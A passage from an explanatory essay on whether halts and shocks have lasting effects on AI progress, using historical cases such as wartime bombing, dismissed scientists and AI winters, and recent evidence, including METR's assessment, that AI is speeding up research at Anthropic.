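Those inputs would also need to vary. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, where costs fall with time, with Wright's law, where they fall with accumulated production. If production halted, costs would keep falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's. When production grows at a steady exponential rate, though, both laws make nearly the same forecasts. They differ most when growth in accumulated production fluctuates widely. AI compute has grown steadily, so the trend data don't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

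Pooling many series, as Farmer and Lafond did, also helps. Labs, countries and skills such as coding or image recognition could each supply a short series. But twenty series provide much less than twenty times the information of one if the same chip shortage or new method affects them all at once.

A large shock with a known date would be the most informative. Take the one-year halt from the earlier example, and suppose that the ECI would otherwise have risen by 14 points a year:

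| Time since restart | Shortfall if the delay fades | Shortfall if it lasts | Difference | Difference after a one-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 points | 14 points | 7 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 years | 4 points | 14 points | 10 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 years | 2 points | 14 points | 12 points | 0.9 points |

The "fades" column assumes that inputs kept growing during the halt. A single ECI score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so after a one-year halt, scores could show which prediction was right within a year or two of the restart, if we knew fairly well how progress would have gone without the halt. The effects of a one-month halt would be too small to tell from noise. Most ordinary ups and downs in AI progress are closer to the one-month case, so wars and other severe disruptions in the history of science and industry are worth examining.

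## What happened after past shocks to science, industry and AI itself?

Data from ordinary years rarely show what caused a slowdown. Suppose a tenth of a lab's researchers leave, and five years later the lab is still behind its rivals. Their departure may have done lasting damage, or they may have left because they saw that the lab was running out of ideas. If a government had expelled them for their religion, the second explanation would be very unlikely.

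Researchers can also measure the size of such an outside event directly. The unit root tests in the previous section infer each shock from the same data used to detect a recovery, which is one reason they need so much of it. Outside events also tend to hit some places harder than others, and unaffected places show roughly what would have happened without the shock.

This kind of comparison measures only relative losses. If every university department in a country lost a fifth of its output forever, comparing the departments with each other would show no effect.

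### Bombed cities

During the Second World War, mostly in its last five months, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. They killed about 300,000 people and left 40 percent of the cities' residents homeless. Most other Japanese cities escaped. The reasons a city was bombed or spared often had nothing to do with its economic prospects. Sapporo was too far from American airfields, and the crew carrying the second atomic bomb dropped it on Nagasaki because clouds hid their first target.

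Donald Davis and David Weinstein used this variation in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), which covers 303 cities. They measured each city's share of the population and estimated

growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × change during the war + other influences

Here ρ is the share of the wartime shock that remained at the end of the recovery period. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of each city's wartime change that bombing caused.

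In the simplest version, ρ was about zero by 1960, so the typical city had completely regained its relative size. After adjusting for how fast each city had grown before the war, 24 percent of the shock remained in 1960 and none in 1965. If 24 percent remains after 13 years, the half-life is about six years, although the statistical uncertainty allows three to eleven. Government reconstruction money made little difference, contributing less than one percentage point to postwar growth of 55 to 96 percent in the most heavily damaged cities.

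Many refugees may have returned to the bombed cities. In cities with casualties, an average of only 1 percent of residents had died, and refugees accounted for most of the remaining population loss. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests of recovery, because the bombs killed at least 21 and 8.5 percent of their residents, respectively. Both cities still returned to their prewar trends, though Hiroshima took longer. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that bombed cities typically regained even their prewar industries.

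Recovery was not inevitable, however. Kohei Takeda and Atsushi Yamagishi studied neighbourhoods in Hiroshima and found that the city's structure recovered within five years. In their model, people and businesses returned largely to be near each other. The model also has a stable outcome in which the centre stays empty because everyone expects everyone else to stay away. Something similar happened in Yokohama, where the occupying forces requisitioned much of the business district after the war. Offices moved elsewhere, and the old district never regained its former position, even after the owners got their land back.

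The bombs left the coastline, the railway routes and most people's skills intact. An AI company whose data centre burned down would be in a similar position if investors still wanted to pay for a new one.

### Bombed laboratories and dismissed scientists

German universities lost people and buildings at different times and in different places. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars. Some science departments lost many of their best researchers, while others lost none. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others.

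Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the dismissal of scientists and the bombing of buildings and equipment affected departments' output. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss moves an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and the second moves it to the 48th. The effect of the dismissals persisted after the effect of the bombing had disappeared.

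Dismissing star scientists did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that lost its stars had trouble hiring good replacements, so the loss sustained itself through the kind of feedback that μ describes.

The departments suffered a lasting loss, but science as a whole may have lost much less, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that US patenting rose by 31 percent in the chemistry fields where émigrés worked. Similarly, if a leading AI lab's best researchers left for a competitor, the lab might never recover its position, but the quality of the world's best models might barely change.

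The comparison between people and buildings is also uneven because ten percent of the staff and ten percent of the buildings don't cost the same to replace. Science in the 1930s needed much less equipment than AI research, which runs its experiments in huge data centres, so the finding that buildings mattered little can't be applied to AI.

### Science without foreign journals

A shock can also cut scientists off from knowledge that still exists. Before the First World War, a new issue of the German journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took 100. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. They kept German scientists out of about 85 percent of international conferences in 1920 and about half in 1925. The boycott officially ended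 in 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared those who had relied on leading research from what became the enemy side in the First World War with those who had relied on that from their own country. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the enemy side, compared with 6 percent for American biologists.

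After World War I began in 1914, the share of references to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85 percent relative to references to research from home. References to enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to cite it. US biochemists published about a third fewer papers per year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as biologists'. The estimated loss for Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, was 55 percent. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost about twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

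The scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up in 1930, four years after the boycott ended. This looks like a level effect or worse, since their rate of work stayed low, but the shock itself may not have been over. Relative to home research, the share of references to recent enemy research was 0.25 lower during the boycott than before the war, and still 0.19 lower after the boycott ended. By this measure, scientists had regained only a small part of their lost access to foreign research.

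The sample is also limited to scientists who already had university positions in 1914. Iaria and colleagues chose this group so that changes in who became a scientist would not distort the results, and they adjusted for career age. But biochemists who trained in the 1920s, when German journals were arriving again, are not in the comparison, so the field could have recovered even if its older members did not.

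Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side also published less, but their loss was smaller and faded. Their contact with foreign colleagues had suffered less and recovered better. The study therefore gives strong evidence that access to the best recent work matters, but only weak evidence about how long a loss lasts once access returns.

### A burst of research

The United States had the opposite kind of shock in the Second World War. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems, and the government closed it soon after the war. A growth model in which ideas get harder to find predicts that the effects of a temporary burst of research like this will fade.

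Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions that OSRD funded and compared places where it had heavily supported a technology with places where it had not. The heavily supported places later produced more patents in those technologies, and high-tech start-ups and employment grew there too. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute them to feedback, because inventors and companies gain from being near others in the same field.

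This could fit the prediction, because an effect that was still visible in 1972 may have been fading all along. The earlier calculation from Jones's figures gave a half-life of 23 years for the whole US economy. At that rate, 44 percent of a boost would remain after 27 years.

The boost may also have outlasted OSRD, because the Cold War brought large new military research budgets and much of that money went to places with wartime experience. If research input stayed above its old path, even the semi-endogenous model predicts a lasting gain. OSRD also needed quick results, so it gave its contracts to capable researchers, and some of the places where they worked might have flourished without it. And a cluster can grow by drawing inventors away from other parts of the country. There is therefore stronger evidence for a lasting change in where Americans did research than in how much they discovered.

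Wartime research also moved American innovation as a whole towards the technologies OSRD had funded. This shift resembles the lock-in that Arthur and Acemoglu describe.

### A burst of production

Wartime military orders provide another test of whether costs fall with accumulated production (Wright's law) or with time (Moore's law). The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, and falling prices also attract more buyers, so lower costs can cause higher production. Wartime governments, however, ordered tanks and aircraft because they were fighting a war. US military production also rose steeply and then fell, which makes its effect on costs easier to separate from that of time.

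Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, collected data on a wide range of wartime products. They separated the fall in costs into two parts:

fall in log cost = a × time passed + b × growth in log cumulative production

The first part follows Moore's law, and only the second would stop if production halted. Lafond and colleagues found that the two parts were about equally important. If a product's cost halved during the war, each part on its own would have cut the cost by about 29 percent.

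Manufacturers keep the experience from a burst of orders, but it matters less as they produce more. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20 percent, and a burst raises the total from 100 units to 200. The product is 20 percent cheaper than it would have been. Once normal production has added 900 units, the total is 1,100 instead of 1,000, and the product is only 3 percent cheaper. For many weapons, though, production collapsed in 1945, so a wartime cost advantage could last much longer.

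The division into two parts is also cruder than it looks. "Time" covers every wartime improvement that didn't depend on a product's own output, including research at OSRD. And high demand can raise productivity without any accumulated experience. Wartime plants close to capacity improved their production methods, bought more parts from outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. Part of what looks like learning from production may therefore be a response to high demand.

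If AI chips resemble wartime products, a halt that cut chip orders would slow the fall in chip costs but not stop it, and labs could use the cheaper chips when the halt ended.

### Economies after crises

For whole economies, the best-known evidence points to lasting losses. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, examined output after financial and political crises in many countries. Output fell and then grew at about its normal rate again, with no significant rebound after financial crises. The persistent loss was about 5 percent after balance of payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and about 10 percent after banking crises. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, found permanent losses after ordinary recessions too.

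Civil wars were a partial exception, because output later recovered some of its losses. That fits Solow's model of recovery from lost capital. A banking crisis, by contrast, reduces investment without destroying buildings.

Many economists doubt that the crises caused all of these losses. A crisis may break out because people realise that future growth will be slower, in which case the slowdown would have come anyway. The boom before a crisis can also make the loss look larger than it was. Suppose an economy can sustain growth of 2 percent a year but grows at 4 percent for five years on borrowed money, which leaves it about 10 percent above its sustainable path. If a crisis then returns it to that path, it appears to have suffered a large permanent loss compared with the boom, although it is where it would have been without the boom or the crisis.

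Cerra and Saxena found excessive optimism about growth before financial crises. They also tested whether their results depended on treating the crises as outside events, and the losses remained. This makes reverse causality less likely to be the full explanation, but the test is weaker evidence than a real outside event, such as a bombing raid, would provide.

Cochrane's objection to the older research on US output applies here too, because Cerra and Saxena also predict growth from growth in the previous few years. With the 23-year half-life, 74 percent of a loss would remain after ten years, which would be hard to tell apart from a permanent loss.

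The long-run effects of banking crises also varied widely around the average. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their old growth rates without regaining the lost output, which is a level effect. Turkey eventually returned to its old trend after the 2000 crisis. Mexico rose above its old trend after 1994, while Japan and Thailand grew more slowly than before and fell further and further below theirs.

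### The AI winters

AI has had its own crises, which researchers call AI winters. The first came in the 1970s. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, the government cut funding for AI at most universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also reduced its support. The second winter began in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by specialists. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed, and DARPA cut its AI funding again.

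Funders cut support in both winters in response to AI's disappointing results, which were partly due to slow computers. Lighthill's main complaint was that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Slow progress in the following years could therefore reflect the lost funding, the slow computers or both.

A later milestone illustrates how much hardware mattered. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition competition by a wide margin, which led many researchers to take up deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. Training it took roughly 4.7 × 10^17 calculations. The table shows how long that many calculations would have taken on some of the fastest computers of earlier decades, at their peak or benchmark speeds.

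| Computer | Year | Calculations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 160 million | 93 years |
| Cray Y-MP | 1988 | 2.7 billion | 5.6 years |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.1 trillion | 5 days |

In the first winter, no amount of AI funding could realistically have paid for this experiment. The Cray-1 didn't have enough memory to hold the network. By 1997 the experiment was barely possible, and only on a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars and belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AlexNet's creators used two graphics chips made for computer games, which had become reasonably easy to program for other purposes around 2007. They also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009.

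The winters probably delayed AlexNet by a few years at most. If more people had been working on neural networks in the 2000s, someone might have tried the experiment soon after the chips and photographs became available. But AlexNet is only one milestone, and a better-funded field might have found other useful methods that needed less computation, or persuaded chip makers to build suitable hardware earlier.

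The growth model also predicts that a winter would be hard to see in the long-run data. Suppose research input was on course to grow 1.5-fold a year, but a winter halved it for six years before it returned to its original path. With λ = 0.6, AI progress would be about 15 months behind at the end of the winter and only three months behind six years later. Douglas and Verstyuk's long data series is too coarse to detect a delay like that.

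So we cannot attribute any measurable delay to the winters. The shocks may have faded quickly, hardware limits may have made the lost research unimportant for a time, or the delay may have lasted but the data are too coarse to show it. The winters therefore offer little support for any of the models.

### The break around 2010

The largest change in AI's recorded history was an acceleration. Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how much computation went into training 123 important AI models. Until about 2010, the amount doubled roughly every 20 months (1.5-fold growth a year), in line with the improvement in chips. After that it doubled roughly every six months (fourfold a year). Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the leading models was similar, at four- to fivefold a year.

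This is the clearest growth effect among the cases here. At the two rates Sevilla and colleagues found, 14 years of faster growth would leave models with about 800,000 times as much training compute as the old trend would have. A change this large and long-lasting is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the data for the early decades are sparse and Sevilla and colleagues chose the date of the break after looking at the data, which Zivot and Andrews warned against.

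AlexNet and the graphics chips showed that more computation could produce better results, and the faster growth that followed lasted because companies kept spending more every year. It therefore doesn't show that a single breakthrough can permanently raise the rate of progress. If chips deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, quadrupling computation annually requires about three times as much money every year, or roughly 75,000 times as much after a decade. Companies could afford this only because training runs around 2010 were so cheap.

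Part of the change was also catch-up. The supercomputer ASCI Red could have handled an AlexNet-sized experiment 15 years before AlexNet, but AI researchers mostly worked on ordinary machines and used a tiny share of the world's computing power. Deep learning gave them a reason to use more of it. Growth that comes from using a larger share of existing computers must eventually end, but here it has supported faster growth for more than a decade.

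Training compute is also an input, and its growth doesn't directly show how fast AI improved. The semi-endogenous model predicts that if the exponential growth rate of all research input roughly triples, the growth rate of capability will eventually do the same. But research input also includes researchers and their ideas, and the number of researchers grew more slowly than compute. No capability scale covers the decades before and after 2010 well enough to check the prediction. Later changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models, are easier to measure but much more recent.

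### Equipment, people, knowledge and demand

These cases look more consistent when sorted by what the shock took away or added.

| What changed | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Bombed Japanese cities | Full recovery of relative size in about 20 years |
| Equipment | Bombed German science departments | Loss disappeared |
| People | Dismissed German scientists | Departments' loss persisted |
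| Access to knowledge | First World War and boycott | No catch-up by 1930, but access was still poor |
| Demand for research | OSRD contracts | Local gains lasted until at least the 1970s |
| Demand for products | US military orders | About half of the fall in costs came from production experience |
| Demand and investment | Banking crises | Average loss of about 10 percent, with little rebound |
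| Demand for research | AI winters | No measurable delay |
| Demand for compute | Deep learning after 2010 | Faster growth for as long as spending kept rising |

Losses of equipment have the best evidence, and their effects faded. People knew what to rebuild and had good reasons to do so. The shocks with lasting effects mostly changed what determines future research input, such as the scientists who attract other scientists or investors' willingness to pay. Those shocks move R, so their effects last unless R recovers.

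But most of the lasting effects are local differences, between one department and another or between one region and the rest of the country. AI policy is often about the frontier, meaning the best models anyone has, and people who leave one place can keep advancing it from somewhere else. If only one company had to halt, its researchers could move to a competitor, and the company might fall permanently behind while the frontier advanced almost as before. If a halt applied everywhere and lasted long enough for researchers to change careers, they would no longer contribute to the frontier.

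## Is the acceleration since 2024 a jump, a faster trend or a compounding one?

AI progress seems to have sped up twice since 2024, first when labs introduced reasoning models and again in late 2025. The best evidence for the second speedup comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Either speedup could be a one-off jump (a level effect), a lasting increase in pace (a growth effect), or compounding progress, in which each gain speeds up the next.

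The growth equation links these possibilities to shapes on a chart. If g is the growth rate of A, the version with feedback implies

yearly growth of g = λn + s × g

The ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so it follows a straight line once g settles, which happens only if s is negative. The ECI grows exponentially if s is zero and outside inputs grow, and even faster if s is positive.

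### Eight curves through the same data

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Each curve represents a different possible path for the pace of progress.

| Curve | Pace of progress | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
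| One straight line | Constant throughout | No acceleration |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Jumps once, then constant at a new rate | Level effect plus growth effect |
| A line that can bend once | Constant at a new rate | Growth effect |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly | Weak compounding |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year | Compounding |
| Power law | Rises without limit | Compounding |
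| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year | Strong compounding |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a finite date | Explosive growth |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released before June 2024 and measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out.

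On three of the four measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. A jump alone would have left them on a line parallel to the old one, so in these data the first acceleration was more than a jump.

The test is much weaker at telling a faster straight line from a compounding curve. Suppose one forecast has the ECI rising at a constant 14 points a year, and another starts at that pace but speeds up by 50 percent a year. After six months they differ by only 0.8 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, about three points in either direction. After two years they differ by 15 points. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and it did not settle on a precise growth rate.

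WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions labs have recently trained them for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend could go undetected. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to train models on with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

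Reinforcement learning could also produce a faster trend that eventually ends. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of a lab's training compute and its share triples every year. After four years the share is 81 percent and can't triple again. From then on, the compute spent on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the lab's total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's data, predicts a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027. The acceleration would then be a level effect spread over several years, although anyone who measured progress partway through would have seen a faster trend.

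### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's previous trend on the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that the model scored about 161 points and that Claude Opus 4.6, from two months earlier, scored about 153. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, the score would have risen by 2.6 points in two months. The actual gain was therefore about five points larger, equivalent to four more months of progress at the old pace.

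Anthropic compared the slopes of the trend before and after a chosen break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The same jump looks much steeper with the later break because the line after it covers only two months.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations that imply very different durations for the gain.

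The jump could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up. It had been behind on the public ECI, so a few months of unusually fast progress might only have closed that gap. In that case, its pace would return to normal, and the frontier across all companies would barely have sped up.

Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. The extra compute would then have produced a gain that Anthropic would otherwise have made later. If compute returned to its old schedule, the next models would improve less than usual until the old trend caught up, so the shock would be transient.

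The third explanation is that models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. A model that can plan two weeks of work may already have most of what it needs to plan two months, so measures such as the time horizon would keep accelerating. One reader of Todd's post objected that junior programmers who can handle a two-week feature don't automatically know how to run a multi-year project.

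The last explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that AI progress was beginning to speed up further progress. This is the amplifying case, and Todd thought it unlikely at the time. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought the real figure was closer to 1.6-fold, which Todd estimated would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs compute. Greenblatt explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as letting employees do everything, including meetings, at four times their normal speed.

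Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, who had worked with an older and weaker generation of models, and described those gains as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". This is good evidence against the feedback explanation for this jump, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld the details.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was on the old trend. This is weak evidence that the effect of Mythos Preview had faded. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger class of models. If it did, Opus 4.7's result shows only that Anthropic's smaller models were still on their own trend. Nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with building Opus 4.7.

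A similar problem affects revenue, which Todd uses as another sign of progress. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Even if each company grows at a steady rate, the total can look like it's compounding, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. That acceleration must stop once Anthropic accounts for most of the total, unless Anthropic's own growth speeds up.

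### What METR found inside Anthropic

Later models should help show which explanation is right, because they will keep getting further from the old trend only if the pace of progress has changed.

METR saw test scores for such models when it assessed Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models.

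METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its estimate on the AECI was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

A jump the size of Mythos Preview's would be too small to produce this result. If the AECI had kept rising at 15.5 points a year and had also gained a one-time five points, it would have risen 20.5 points over the year. That is 1.3 times the old pace, which is below METR's confidence interval. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace would have added 29 points.

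But the confidence interval covers only statistical noise, and the result also depends on how the analyst handles the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices, and fall to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A five-point jump on an unchanged trend would fit comfortably within the lower part of that range.

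METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the recent rise isn't real and Anthropic's true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would have raised their past scores and made the industry's old trend look steeper than it was, but wouldn't change the 1.9 for Anthropic.

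The tasks METR measured also have clear instructions and answers that a program or language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Epoch AI's study of the first acceleration has the same weakness.

METR guessed that AI itself causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the following year. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

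Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed information that it thought could help its competitors, and the public report lacks the main evidence for the 80 percent figure. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain even after seeing it.

Anthropic's published estimate was lower. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*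 (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Why unreleased models matter

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz argues that recent internal models rule this out because they continue to pull away from the old trend. Adding these models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

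The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but newer models should have lowered the estimate if Mythos Preview had been an isolated step, because a step adds less to the average pace as time passes. Five extra points add 10 points a year to the pace when averaged over six months, 5 over a year and 2.5 over two years.

The company also chooses which internal models to test and when, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. If a chart dates old models by their public release and new ones by the end of their training, the newest points appear too early. With a typical delay of two months between the two dates, 14 months of progress would seem to fit into 12, and the pace would look 17 percent too fast.

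More internal results have appeared since METR finished its work. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, on charts that Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. This is further evidence against an isolated step in April, although the November result could be a second step.

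### Why a constant speed-up would fade

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, AI must become more and more helpful to keep up that pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute is still growing at its old rate, algorithms must provide all the extra progress needed to double the overall rate. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they used to provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup.

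Better algorithms require both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, the pace of algorithmic progress scales with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of a two- to threefold speedup therefore implies four to nine times as much labour.

That would be enough only at the start. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, and in the semi-endogenous model a one-off boost to research input has no lasting effect on growth. The earlier illustrative AI example shows how quickly this would happen. There, λ = 0.6, β = 1 and research input normally grows 2.5-fold a year, with all of that growth coming from outside. Immediately doubling the pace of progress takes 3.2 times the normal research input.

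| Time since the speed-up began | Pace if research input stays at 3.2 times normal | Input needed to keep the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2.0 times normal | 3.2 times normal |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 20 |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 50 |

If AI gave researchers the same amount of help forever, most of the acceleration would be gone within two years, though AI would stay ahead of its old path. To hold the doubled pace, the help would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic has been moving faster for some time, so Cotra thinks the gain in labour may now have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, of about twelvefold. Both figures are uncertain, because Cotra's depends on several rough assumptions and METR has previously found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

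The pace of progress can double without progress compounding. If AI's help grows 2.5-fold a year in this example, net feedback s rises from −1 to −0.5, and the pace settles at twice its old value. Rising difficulty still outweighs feedback, so a steady doubling, even one caused entirely by AI, would be a growth effect, and a later shock would still fade. For progress to compound, s would have to rise above zero, and the pace would have to keep increasing well beyond a factor of two.

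### More compute for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic did not expand its experiment compute faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic had good reason to do so. When AI lets researchers write and test ideas faster, chips for running the tests become more valuable, so a sensible company would give researchers more of them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the compute used to train a final model is separate from the compute used for experiments.

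Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples the effective labour and the company also triples its experiment compute, progress triples. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same proportions would attribute 44 percent of the acceleration to AI directly, 36 percent to additional experiment compute and the remaining 20 percent to other causes. AI's share falls below half but is still the largest of the three.

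Under this formula, AI would have to increase effective labour 7.4-fold to triple algorithmic progress if compute stayed the same, but only threefold if compute tripled too. That makes METR's conclusion easier to reconcile with modest estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity.

Tadepalli inferred the increase in compute from what a rational company would do, because Anthropic's figures are not public. The inference also depends on compute not becoming much more expensive as the company uses more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

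Whether the acceleration lasts depends less on the split between labour and compute than on why the company bought the compute. If it wanted to run more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, the purchase is part of the feedback that μ measures, even though it is recorded as spending on compute. But this part of the feedback can run out, because a company can move chips from serving customers to research only until research has most of them. After that, further growth depends on new data centres, which are slower and more expensive to add.

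### Two accelerations with different sources

The second acceleration could still be the last part of the first if it came only from labs continuing to expand reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is one way to check, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning begins.

The arrival of reasoning models barely shows up in this measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the AECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reasoning models made most of their gains in the later stage of training.

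The change in 2026 does appear in models' loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's codebase. Loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Anthropic's unreleased November model also had a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心. More reinforcement learning can't explain these improvements.

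The loss data are an imperfect measure of whether the acceleration will last. The steeper part of OpenAI's curve covers less than a year and only a few models, so it could be one large improvement rather than a new trend. Models trained on more code would also do better on this test without improving as much elsewhere. And if loss falls seven times as fast, that doesn't mean progress is seven times as fast.

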